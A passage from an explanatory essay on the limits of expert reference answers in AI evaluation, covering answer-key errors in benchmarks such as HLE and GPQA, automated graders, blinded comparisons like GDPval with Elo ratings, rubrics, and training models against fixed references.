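| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
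| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every score without changing the order of the models on the full exam, though they narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from seven points to five. They also made the models look better at judging their own reliability, because a model that is confident and right appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions.

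The changed questions were easier than the others. Grok scored 43% on them after correction and, by the estimate above, about 24% on the rest of the exam. One would expect this if easy questions got into the exam because their reference answers were wrong.

Another possible explanation is that some "corrections" replaced an expert's answer with a mistake that many models make, since the repair process used AI models' earlier answers as evidence. Experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen model gained about as much as its competitors, but only a check by people who hadn't seen the models' answers could rule this out.

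The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% when Artificial Analysis tested it in October 2026. The reliability of that score still depends on how many errors remain in the answer key.

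### Filtering questions by agreement

*GPQA*, an older science benchmark, had a stronger safeguard. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked people who had or were pursuing PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write difficult multiple-choice questions. A second specialist in the field answered each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions with full access to the web, spending an average of more than 30 minutes on each.

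The specialists chose the author's answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Excluding clear mistakes that the specialists later recognized, their figure rises to 74%. For the remaining quarter, either the answer key was wrong or the specialist remained mistaken or unconvinced.

Answering a question independently is a better check than reading someone else's solution. A reviewer may accept a mistake in a plausible explanation, but a specialist who hasn't seen the explanation will rarely choose the same wrong option by chance. Rein, Hou and colleagues used independent answers to select 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond. For nearly all of them, both specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had not.

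The filter should remove most accidental errors from the answer key, but not a misconception shared by the whole field. It also discards sound questions that only one or two people in a field could answer. Because a question was included only if the specialists succeeded on it, their score on the selected questions overstates how well other specialists would do. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that new experts with PhDs, whom it recruited to answer GPQA Diamond, scored about 70%.

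In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because AI systems' scores were too close to the maximum to tell the systems apart. Those high scores are indirect evidence that the filter worked, unless the systems are repeating errors in the answer key, which could happen if the answers had leaked into their training data.

### Literature reviews by researchers and by AI

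A multiple-choice filter doesn't help with a question such as "What methods exist for imaging living neurons, and how do they compare?", because no single paper has the answer and good researchers would choose different papers to discuss. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore used experts' answers in a blinded comparison with AI answers, not as an answer key.

PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, physics and biomedicine answered 108 questions about the scientific literature, citing sources and taking roughly an hour per question. Researchers with similar qualifications then compared these answers with AI answers. Many of these judges had also written answers for the study, but none judged answers to their own questions.

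OpenScholar is a system that searches a library of 45 million papers and drafts an answer from what it finds. The judges preferred its answers to the experts' 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o to write, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only 32% of the time when it worked without the library. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the results still show that the same model did much better against the experts when it could look things up.

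The judges often said they chose an answer for its coverage, meaning how much of the relevant research it discussed. But OpenScholar's answers were also at least twice as long as the experts', so its lead might have come from length alone. Asai, He and colleagues tested this by having its answers cut to an average of 333 words, close to the experts' length. The judges still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie on 75% of questions. Shortening may have had some effect, since that figure includes ties and comes from a smaller sample, but length is unlikely to have been the main reason for the win. The system probably covered more because an expert with one hour can read only a few papers.

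A judge can prefer an answer for its coverage without checking whether its sources exist. In a separate test, GPT-4o without the library invented 78% to 90% of its citations. Anyone can detect invented citations by searching for the papers, whatever they think of the writing.

### Researchers near a topic and deep in it

A degree in the right field is not enough to qualify someone to judge such answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied how experts judge long AI-written reports on computer science questions, and how well an automated grader matches their judgments. The grader scores each report on whether it covers the necessary points, whether its paragraphs are relevant, and whether its citations support its claims. Four of the experts had PhDs and the fifth had a master's degree, and each ranked three reports at a time.

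Two experts agreed on 55% of the comparisons, if cases where only one of them called a tie count as disagreements. A more lenient treatment of ties raises the figure to 82.9%. Agreement also depends on which systems are in the study. Hwang and colleagues found 73% agreement when they looked only at reports from the best and worst of six systems, and 55% for reports from the best two. A low rate can therefore mean that the reports were about equally good, rather than that the experts were unreliable.

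The experts also had different priorities. One tended to prefer reports they had rated relevant and complete, while another gave more weight to citations. Averaging their rankings produces a usable order of systems but gives little evidence of whether a particular report is right.

Hwang and colleagues then varied how well the experts knew the topic. As *near-experts*, they judged reports on existing questions they had picked as within or close to their field. As *deep experts*, they wrote new questions about subjects they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

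| Agreement with the automated grader | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which report is better overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Coverage of necessary points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance of paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Whether claims have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The experts gave an overall preference in the first row and rated the quality in question directly in the others. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader's judgments are closer to a near-expert's than to a deep expert's. They suggest people who know the literature well expect more support for each claim. The conclusion is plausible, but the study had only 60 comparisons in the first group and 75 in the second, so an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The questions also differed between the groups.

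Hwang and colleagues got clearer results from a follow-up experiment. They took the ten questions in each group on which the expert and the grader disagreed most, and found 151 disputes over whether a passage was relevant. They showed the experts each dispute, along with any reasoning the grader had given. The experts could keep their own judgment, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective.

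Both groups kept their original judgment only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the grader's view significantly more often than deep experts, who were more likely to accept it as reasonable without sharing it. In the warfarin case, a doctor who had marked the warning about naproxen as irrelevant might switch after learning that naproxen carries the same danger. A specialist in blood clotting would already know that, but might think the warning didn't belong in a short reply.

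So in about five cases out of six, the expert did not stand by their first judgment. An evaluator who used the first judgments as the gold standard would have counted all 151 disputes as the grader's mistakes. But the switches don't prove that the grader was right. Near-experts may have deferred to confident reasoning they weren't equipped to challenge, and the study didn't control for this. Researchers could do so by showing experts equally fluent arguments for judgments known to be wrong. If near-experts switched just as often, their revisions would be weak evidence of who was right.

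### Experts as authors and as checkers

It is easier for an expert to check whether a given source supports a particular claim than to write an answer key, which requires thinking of everything a good answer needs.

Hwang and colleagues have some evidence that experts find it harder to list the important points than to recognize them. They gave their experts three rubrics for the same question and asked which was best. One came from human experts, one from a language model working from memory, and one from a program that collected the important points from many AI reports and merged them. The merged rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, the language model's 40% and the human-written ones 28%. The test favored long lists, since the experts were judging mainly by coverage. Still, the experts recognized many points as important that the human-written rubrics had apparently left out.

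In another test, 15 researchers checked 80 claims from AI reports against excerpts from the cited papers. They agreed with the automated grader 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disputes, the grader had accepted a claim that the researcher considered only partly supported or unsupported. The agreement was unimpressive, but anyone can settle these disputes by reading the excerpts, and a developer who does so can see that the grader is too lenient.

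An error in an answer key can go unnoticed for years. Checkers can also be wrong, because they may misread a paper or rely on one that is mistaken, and they need more time than the exam's reviewers had. But they give reasons for their verdicts, which others can examine for mistakes.

The cheapest way to use checkers is to send them only the questions on which an AI system contradicts the key. Zhai and colleagues did something similar when they re-examined questions that strong models consistently failed. This finds many errors, but used alone, it can only raise the system's score, and it misses errors that the system shares with the key. In the earlier example, System B was right on 85 of 100 questions and repeated 10 of the expert's errors. If a perfect checker reviewed only the 15 answers that contradicted the expert, System B's score would rise from 85% to 95%, ten points above its true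 accuracy. To catch shared errors, the checker would also have to review a random sample of the answers that matched.

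## AI answers that are better than the reference answer

A checker who reviewed the doctor's two sentences to the warfarin patient would probably pass them, since they contain no serious mistake. The AI's reply was still better in at least one respect, its caution about acetaminophen. An evaluation based on reference answers may nevertheless give the AI fewer points. The general argument is short:

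1. An answer scores higher the closer it comes to the reference answer.
2. Some AI answers differ from the reference because they are better.
3. The score therefore penalizes some improvements.

The conclusion is true if both premises are, but the size of the penalty depends on how many of the differences are improvements. Suppose an expert and three AI systems each answer 100 questions, and a system gets a point whenever its answer matches the expert's.

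| System | Matches the expert | Differs and is worse | Differs and is better | Score | At least as good as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 64% |
| Strong | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 90% |
| Strongest | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 100% |

The score is fairly accurate for the weak system, because nearly all of its differences from the expert's answers are mistakes. The strong system gives 26 more answers that are at least as good as the expert's, but scores only 10 points higher. The strongest system gets the lowest score. Reference answers therefore work best while AI is clearly worse than the expert, as machine translation was in 2002.

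### How a sound addition loses points

The penalty also depends on what the evaluator means by "closer". The AI's reply to the warfarin patient makes about eight statements. Three match the doctor's: the advice to avoid ibuprofen, the warning that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and the advice to take acetaminophen instead. The other five are the warning about naproxen, the doubled risk, the caution about acetaminophen, the warning signs, and the request to call the clinic.

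A grader that measures precision treats sound additions as irrelevant, which lowers the score. Only three of the AI's eight statements are in the reference, so precision is 37.5%. Recall is 100%, which gives an F1 score of 55%. If the AI deleted all five additions, its F1 score would rise to 100%.

A grader that looks for contradictions may mark a sound correction, such as the caution about acetaminophen, as an error. The AI can avoid that penalty only by leaving out the caution, as the doctor did.

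If the grader measures only recall, an answer gets full marks for saying what the doctor thought of, and the additions don't change its score. A developer comparing the long reply with a three-statement version would see the same score for both. If the evaluation also deducts points for length, the shorter version could score higher.

The first premise holds for precision and contradiction checks, which penalize an answer for improving on the reference. It holds only partly for recall, which caps the score but doesn't directly penalize improvement. It doesn't hold for a blinded comparison, which neither caps the score nor penalizes improvement.

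### When people accept an answer that the grader rejects

*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) presents a program that measures recall for long answers. The program splits the reference answer and the AI's answer into separate facts, finds the AI's facts that most resemble each reference fact, and asks a language model whether they imply it.

The paper tested whether language models could stand in for human judges by comparing the two on 80 pairs of facts from ExpertQA, a collection of questions from experts in 32 fields. Experts had rated the reference facts for relevance and correctness, although the paper describes the reference answers as written by experts in one place and GPT-based in another. The majority verdict of the human judges agreed closely with that of three AI graders, with a kappa of 0.85. Most disagreements were over matches that people accepted and the AI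 graders rejected.

In one case, the reference answer discussed investment and job creation, while the AI's answer covered the loss of market access and economic uncertainty. People accepted the AI's broader answer, but the graders did not. In another case, the reference answer on professional ethics had two parts: communicating conflicts between values and explaining the basis of one's ideals. People accepted the AI's answer even though it covered only the first part, but the graders rejected it.

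The human judges may have been wrong. Losing market access is different from creating jobs, and a strict measure of recall should count the reference's point as missing. The judges were computer scientists who had written the paper themselves. They seem to have judged whether the answer dealt well with the subject, which may be more useful to know but isn't what recall measures.

A later error check by Ardestani and colleagues provides clearer evidence of a penalty. They examined 50 difficult samples from ExpertQA and found that the version of their program using the model Qwen wrongly rejected a valid match in 12% of them. Across their three datasets, the causes of such rejections included unfamiliar professional terms, paraphrases, and relevant extra context. An AI system that adds relevant context can therefore lose credit even for a point it shares with the reference.

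### One grader that did better without the reference

An evaluator can try to remove the ceiling by telling the grader that an answer may be better than the reference. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,302 Chinese writing tasks, including fiction, speeches and contracts. Each task has a reference text, usually by a professional writer. On most qualities, an AI text gets 1 to 4 points if it is worse than the reference, 5 to 7 if it is comparable, and 8 to 10 if it is better.

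They then tested whether automated graders need the reference. On a sample of 300, they compared each grader's ranking of AI systems with the ranking from human ratings, both with and without giving the grader the reference. The table gives the correlations. "Tree-of-Writing" is their own method, which scores qualities such as logic and language separately and combines the scores using weights chosen for each task.

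| Grader and method | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, baseline | 0.160 | 0.697 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.716 | 0.423 |
| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.723 | 0.749 |
| DeepSeek, baseline | 0.688 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.585 | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.748 | 0.714 |

DeepSeek did somewhat better with the reference under all three methods. The model in the first row did much better with the reference when it also had a rubric, but without one, the reference seems to have hurt its performance markedly.

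The difference in the first row could also be chance, because the correlations are based on only nine AI systems. Those nine systems form 36 pairs. Another statistic in the paper, Kendall's correlation, implies that Gemini put 22 of those pairs in the same order as the human raters when it had the reference, and 28 when it didn't.

Feng and colleagues also replaced the human references with AI-written ones. Gemini's baseline correlation rose from 0.160 to 0.730 when the reference came from DeepSeek-V3, so something about the human texts may have interfered with its grading. They conclude that human references generally work better, which is true of Gemini with the other two methods, but DeepSeek's correlations were higher under every method when the references came from o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To find out whether a reference helps a particular grader, an evaluator will have to test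 that grader with the prompt it will actually use.

### What graders get wrong without an expert's answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against letting the grader rely on its own knowledge, which is one possible remedy if references hold back good answers. For the study, financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each pair. In one example, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. Her total cost is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so her expense for the nine months to December is $7,875.

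Experts judged 1,200 AI answers to these questions and to 40 corrected ones from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Five language models then graded the same answers. In one test, a grader had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was correct. The table shows how well GPT-4o's choices agreed with the experts', measured by kappa.

| Reference in view | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
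|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o graded fairly well without help on questions it could answer. On the others it was unreliable, and it got worse when given its own answer as the reference, because that answer was wrong. With the expert's answer, it graded these questions almost as well as the ones it could answer. Phi 4 gained the most of the five graders. On the questions it had got wrong, it went from no better than chance to 0.75 with the expert's answer.

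Krumdick and colleagues also tested faulty references, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. They edited the experts' answers to contain a mistake that changed the result, and in another condition supplied an answer to a completely different question. These are the kappas across all five graders:

| Reference | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
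| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer with a mistake added | 0.21 |

Giving graders a wrong reference was worse than giving them none, mainly because they marked correct answers as wrong when those answers contradicted it. On questions that the grader could answer itself, agreement fell from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. On questions that it couldn't answer, agreement barely changed (0.22 without a reference and 0.24 with a wrong one). Graders usually followed the wrong reference, though they occasionally detected the mistake and overruled it.

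A flawed reference may do more harm as graders improve, unless they also become more willing to overrule it. Flawed references are common enough for this to matter. When researchers checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, they found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

The study is strong evidence that ignorant graders need help, but weaker evidence about answers that improve on a sound reference. Each of its questions has one correct result, such as $7,875, and an answer can improve on that only by explaining it better. The experts could also see the reference answers when they judged the AI's, and for the finance questions the experts came from the same team that wrote the references. If a reference contained a mistake that the team had missed, the experts and the automated grader would probably both have followed it, and that would have counted as agreement.

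The graders are also old, and a leading model in late 2026 could probably answer most of these finance questions without a reference. But evaluators most need a grader for questions that the best systems still get wrong, and a grader built on one of those systems will often get them wrong too.

### Human answers as context and as opponents

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 438 instructions for *HREF*, such as summarizing a passage or writing a poem about tacos, each with a human-written response. People compared pairs of AI responses without seeing the human response, so it couldn't influence their judgments. Automated graders then compared the same pairs, with and without the human response in the prompt.

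The human response usually raised graders' agreement with people a little. GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and that of the best grader, Llama-3.1-70B, rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. The smallest grader's fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. People agreed with one another only 67.0% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The effect on Llama-3.1-70B varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Without human response | With human response |
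|---|---|---|
| Answering from a given text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Creative and other writing | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

The number of acceptable answers can't fully explain when a reference helps. If it did, a reference would help most when there are few good answers and get in the way when there are many. The results for answering from a text, reasoning over numbers and brainstorming fit that pattern, but those for writing and fact checking don't.

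Lyu and colleagues also asked the graders to choose between the human response and an AI response. All four strongly preferred the AI response. The researchers think the graders favor the style of AI writing and overlook qualities such as correctness. That may be right, but some of the AI responses may also have been better than the human ones. The people in the study only compared AI responses with each other, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred the human responses.

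Giving graders a human response as context also helped reduce their bias toward longer responses. The researchers had chosen the pairs so that longer and shorter responses were about equally common, which let them measure this bias. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest bias of the four graders. When it was shown the human response, it chose the longer response only 1.4 percentage points more often than the shorter one. Seeing a concise human answer may make a grader less likely to reward padding.

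### Better, or just longer and more confident

The second premise, that some AI answers are better where they differ from the reference, is plausible but harder to establish in a particular case. A grader may prefer the AI's two paragraphs to the doctor's two sentences for their content, their length or their confident tone.

It helps to ask of each addition whether it is true and whether it would change what the patient does. The warning about naproxen passes, because a patient who has only heard that ibuprofen is dangerous might buy naproxen instead. The caution about acetaminophen also passes, at least for someone who expects a week of back pain. The warning signs pass because the patient can use them to decide when to get help. The statement that the combination doubles the risk of bleeding is also true, but most patients who have just read "do not take ibuprofen" will avoid the drug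 anyway, so the statement mostly adds length unless the patient is reluctant to follow the advice.

Fact-checkers should preferably see a list of claims and sources instead of the full reply, because good prose can make a weak claim sound convincing. Evaluators can also shorten the AI's answer to the length of the expert's and compare the two again, as researchers did with OpenScholar's literature reviews.

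Automated graders also need to be tested for whether they reward changes unrelated to quality, because some do. Feng and colleagues took 50 AI-written texts and damaged them by dropping paragraphs, repeating them, or converting the text to a different genre. One grader, which chose its own criteria for each task, gave the original texts an average score of 6.82 and scored them 0.82 higher on average after they were turned into poems, even though turning a report into a poem ruins it as a report. An evaluator shouldn't trust a grader like that to recognize an answer that is better than the reference.

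The same benchmark gives some evidence of how often AI writing beats a professional's. Before choosing their references, Feng and colleagues had human experts compare each original human text with texts from GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two experts reviewed each set and agreed 96.7% of the time. They preferred an AI text on 137 of the 1,302 tasks, or 10.5%. The professionals were clearly ahead, since the human text would have lost about three quarters of the time if all four had been equally good. But an evaluator who assumed the human text was always best would have been wrong on about one task in ten, and probably more often with current models. The researchers replaced those 137 human texts with the AI texts the experts preferred, so some of the benchmark's "human references" are AI-written.

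Machine translation was an early case where, for some sentences, a machine's output could be a better standard than a human translator's. In 2023 the organizers of the metrics competition at WMT, the field's main annual evaluation, found that some human reference translations were bad enough to distort the results for certain language pairs. They experimented with synthetic references, assembled from machine translations that human raters had scored highly.

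A bilingual rater can compare a human and a machine translation with the original text and mark the errors in each, without assuming that either is correct. Most advice has no original to check against. A rater can tell from the warfarin patient's message whether a reply answered the question, but has to look elsewhere to learn whether the reply was right.

### An answer that experts believed until October 2026

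Mathematics provides the clearest case of an AI answer that is better than the experts'. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-digit numbers is to multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes a computer about n² steps. Experts once believed that no method could take fundamentally fewer steps.

Anatoly Karatsuba proved them wrong in 1960. Scientific American illustrates his method with 12 × 34, which normally takes four small multiplications (1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4). His method needs only three. It computes 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8, and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, the sum of the two skipped products. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. The saving is trivial here but grows quickly when the method is applied repeatedly to long numbers.

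Later methods use the Fourier transform, which converts the digits into a form where the computer only has to multiply matching positions. These methods approached n log n steps. For numbers with a million digits, n² is a trillion and n log n is about 20 million. Gidney (2015), in *Things I Can't Solve*, described n log n as "conjectured-to-be-optimal", though nobody had quite reached it. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached it in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, confirming a conjecture from 1971. *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019) is a news article about their work.

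On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. David Harvey, who helped find the n log n method, confirmed in a note that month that experts had widely believed that method was the best possible.

Suppose an evaluator had asked a leading expert in September for the smallest number of steps, up to a constant factor, and the expert had written "n log n". An AI system that gave the new algorithm in October would have failed, and so would any later system that had learned of it. A more careful expert might have written that n log n was the best known and probably optimal. That would have been true in September, but a grader with only the reference to go on would still have rejected the AI's answer.

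A grader who can read the proof doesn't need the expert's opinion. The proof has to show that the algorithm always gives the right product and that it takes fewer steps when the numbers are long enough. Neither point depends on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is, and everyone already agreed that fewer steps would be better. If the AI had asserted that multiplication could be done faster than n log n without giving an algorithm, the grader would have been right to go with the experts.

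Two other results from 2026 are similar. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how an OpenAI model refuted this by constructing sets of points with more such pairs. The model raised the exponent only from 1 to about 1 + 10⁻³⁸, but that was enough, and a human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised it to about 1.014. In November, OpenAI released a preprint arguing that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, this would overturn a long-standing conjecture that matrices can be multiplied almost as fast as they can be written down, though a computer has checked only part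 of the proof. The AI's result was more optimistic than the experts for integers and more pessimistic for matrices, so if the matrix proof holds, a grader couldn't have judged both correctly by always favoring the more optimistic answer or always favoring the more pessimistic one.

Even in mathematics, the evaluator has to be clear about the question. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains that most of these algorithms are "galactic", meaning they help only with numbers far larger than anyone will ever use. An engineer who asks how to multiply two large numbers quickly should still get the September answer. Buterin also notes that the October algorithm has already been surpassed, so an evaluator who corrected the answer key in October would have had to correct it again within weeks.

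Most open-ended tasks have nothing like a proof. Abigail's lease comes close, since anyone can redo the calculation. A doctor can look up the bleeding data behind the naproxen warning, but there is still some room for argument about a particular patient. Whether to mention naproxen at all is a matter of judgment, as is whether the shop owner should move out before talking to the landlord. In such cases, an AI answer better than the expert's can look much like a confidently wrong one, and the grader may be able to tell them apart only by asking more experts.

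### Training an AI system against a fixed reference

Developers also use reference answers to train AI systems, so the penalty affects what the systems learn. A system that earns more reward for staying close to the doctor's reply will learn to leave out the caution about acetaminophen.

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small language model for writing better texts than the references. An automated grader compared each of the model's texts with a reference text and gave 1 point if the model's was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse. The references were written by AI, so the study is about fixed references in general, not expert answers specifically.

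Training against references that were too good lowered the model's score. The model scored 83.7 on a writing benchmark before this training and 87.0 after training with references from Qwen-Plus, a somewhat stronger model. When the references were the best available text for each task, it scored only 82.5. The researchers attribute the drop to the model almost never beating the references early in training, which gave it too little feedback to learn from. They also warn that weak references stop being useful once the model beats them easily, but the effect was small here, since training against the model's own early texts still gave 86.8.

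To solve this, they used a series of references for each task, ordered from worst to best. The model starts against the weakest and moves to the next whenever its own answer is judged better. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 82.2 before training to 84.5, compared with 83.4 when the same references were in no particular order. Training the model to imitate high-quality references did not help, as its average was 82.0. Language models graded all these benchmarks, but people who compared texts on 100 tasks also preferred the models trained to compete with the references.

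When the model beats the strongest reference in the series, the program keeps using that reference because it has no better one. Once the model wins nearly every time, further improvement earns no extra reward until someone writes a better answer.

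## Expert answers as opponents and as sources of scoring criteria

To give an AI answer credit for being better than an expert's, an evaluator can use a blinded comparison or a rubric instead of checking whether the two answers match. In a blinded comparison, the expert's answer is an opponent that the AI can beat. A rubric turns the expert's knowledge into criteria that many different answers can meet. Both methods still depend on experts, who must recognize the better answer in a comparison and anticipate everything that matters when writing a rubric.

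### GDPval's comparisons with professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study and the best-known blinded comparison, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. In one task, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied finished versions. They estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average. A few very long tasks raise that figure, and the median in the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public is five hours.

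An expert from the same occupation reads the request and its files, then ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Every model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work. Each comparison took over an hour, so the 1,980 comparisons per model would take one expert roughly a year of full-time work.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists an official OpenAI score of 84.9% from April 2026, without naming the model. Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard reports wins alone separately from wins plus ties, and LLM Reference doesn't specify which figure it lists. If the 84.9% includes ties, AI went within seven months from roughly even with professionals to matching or beating them on about five tasks in six.

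A win rate counts every loss the same, but a company choosing a model would care a great deal about how bad the losses are. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the experts judged its work unfit for use in about 29% of their ratings. That includes roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category for work that, for example, insults a customer or gives the wrong diagnosis. The most common rating was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's.

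In another 23% of the ratings, experts judged GPT-5's work to be better after all. Experts would presumably have reversed some of its wins too if asked to look again, so these reversals don't show that its win rate was too low.

### Does a win rate have an upper limit?

Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among GDPval's advantages. Once models beat the professionals too easily, an evaluator can replace the professionals' work with a strong model's. This solves the problem of a weak opponent, but someone still has to judge the comparisons.

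GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each pair is better, and graders are equally accurate and make independent errors, each grader is right about 82% of the time. A system that did better than the professional on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons.

The real limit is probably higher, because large differences in quality are easier to see, as they were for the experts who judged AI research reports. For the same reason, replacing a weak opponent with a strong one gives the score room to rise again but makes each comparison harder to judge.

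Graders may not recognize some improvements. A doctor who doesn't know that acetaminophen can strengthen warfarin's effect may think the AI's warning about it is needless and prefer a reply without one. A stronger opponent wouldn't help, since the same doctor would still be choosing. Giving the doctor a reference book and time to look the claim up would help, though the evaluation would then no longer measure preference alone.

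### Human work on a scale with AI models

Because expert grading is so expensive, the testing company Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks with AI judges instead. Its version, GDPval-AA, compares two models' work at a time and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The difference between two ratings implies a win rate:

expected win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

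Equal ratings imply a 50% win rate, and a 400-point lead implies 91%. In an example from *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 121 points on an early version of the scale, which implies a win rate of about 67%.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a second version that set human performance at 1000. The last column below applies the formula to its ratings.

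| Model | Rating | Implied win rate against human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 96% |

These win rates are much higher than OpenAI's score from two months earlier. A win rate of 84.9% corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, or a rating of 1300. The models and their tools may have differed, but AI judges may also rate AI work higher than human experts do.

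Artificial Analysis also doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the rating for human work. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, objected to both this and the reliance on AI judges.

Ratings can also imply results that nobody has observed. If model A beats human work ten times for each loss, and model B beats model A at the same rate, the formula implies that B would beat human work a hundred times for each loss. But B might beat A only because its slides look better, and good slides may matter less against a professional whose numbers are right. Under its current rules, Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, which ranks them efficiently. If it did the same in June, the leading models would rarely have been compared with work rated 800 points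 lower, and the 99% would be largely an extrapolation.

A rating far above 1000 means that judges prefer the model's work very consistently, but the work may be only slightly better. For example, a copy of a professional's report with only the typos corrected could win nearly every comparison against the original and get a very high rating, though it would be worth hardly any more to the client.

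The current version no longer uses human work as the fixed point of the scale and instead sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 1861 on the June scale, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, but has 1730 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The current leader, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1866, but this doesn't mean it is 866 points above human professionals, as it would have on the old scale.

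### How a rubric assigns points

Unlike a comparison, a rubric can show whether an answer is good enough. Suppose a physician writes five criteria for replies to the warfarin patient. The table gives the scores for four replies: the doctor's two sentences, the AI's two paragraphs, one that suggests a heating pad, and one that says to take acetaminophen "as often as you like."

| Criterion | Points | Doctor | AI | Heating pad | Unlimited acetaminophen |
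|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests a safer way to relieve the pain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks the patient to call if they have already taken ibuprofen | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends naproxen or a similar drug | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (out of 25) | | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

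The heating pad gets full credit because the third criterion describes a goal instead of naming a drug. If the physician had written the criterion as "recommends acetaminophen", the same reply would have lost five points. The AI also scores higher than the doctor, which couldn't happen if the doctor's reply were the reference answer.

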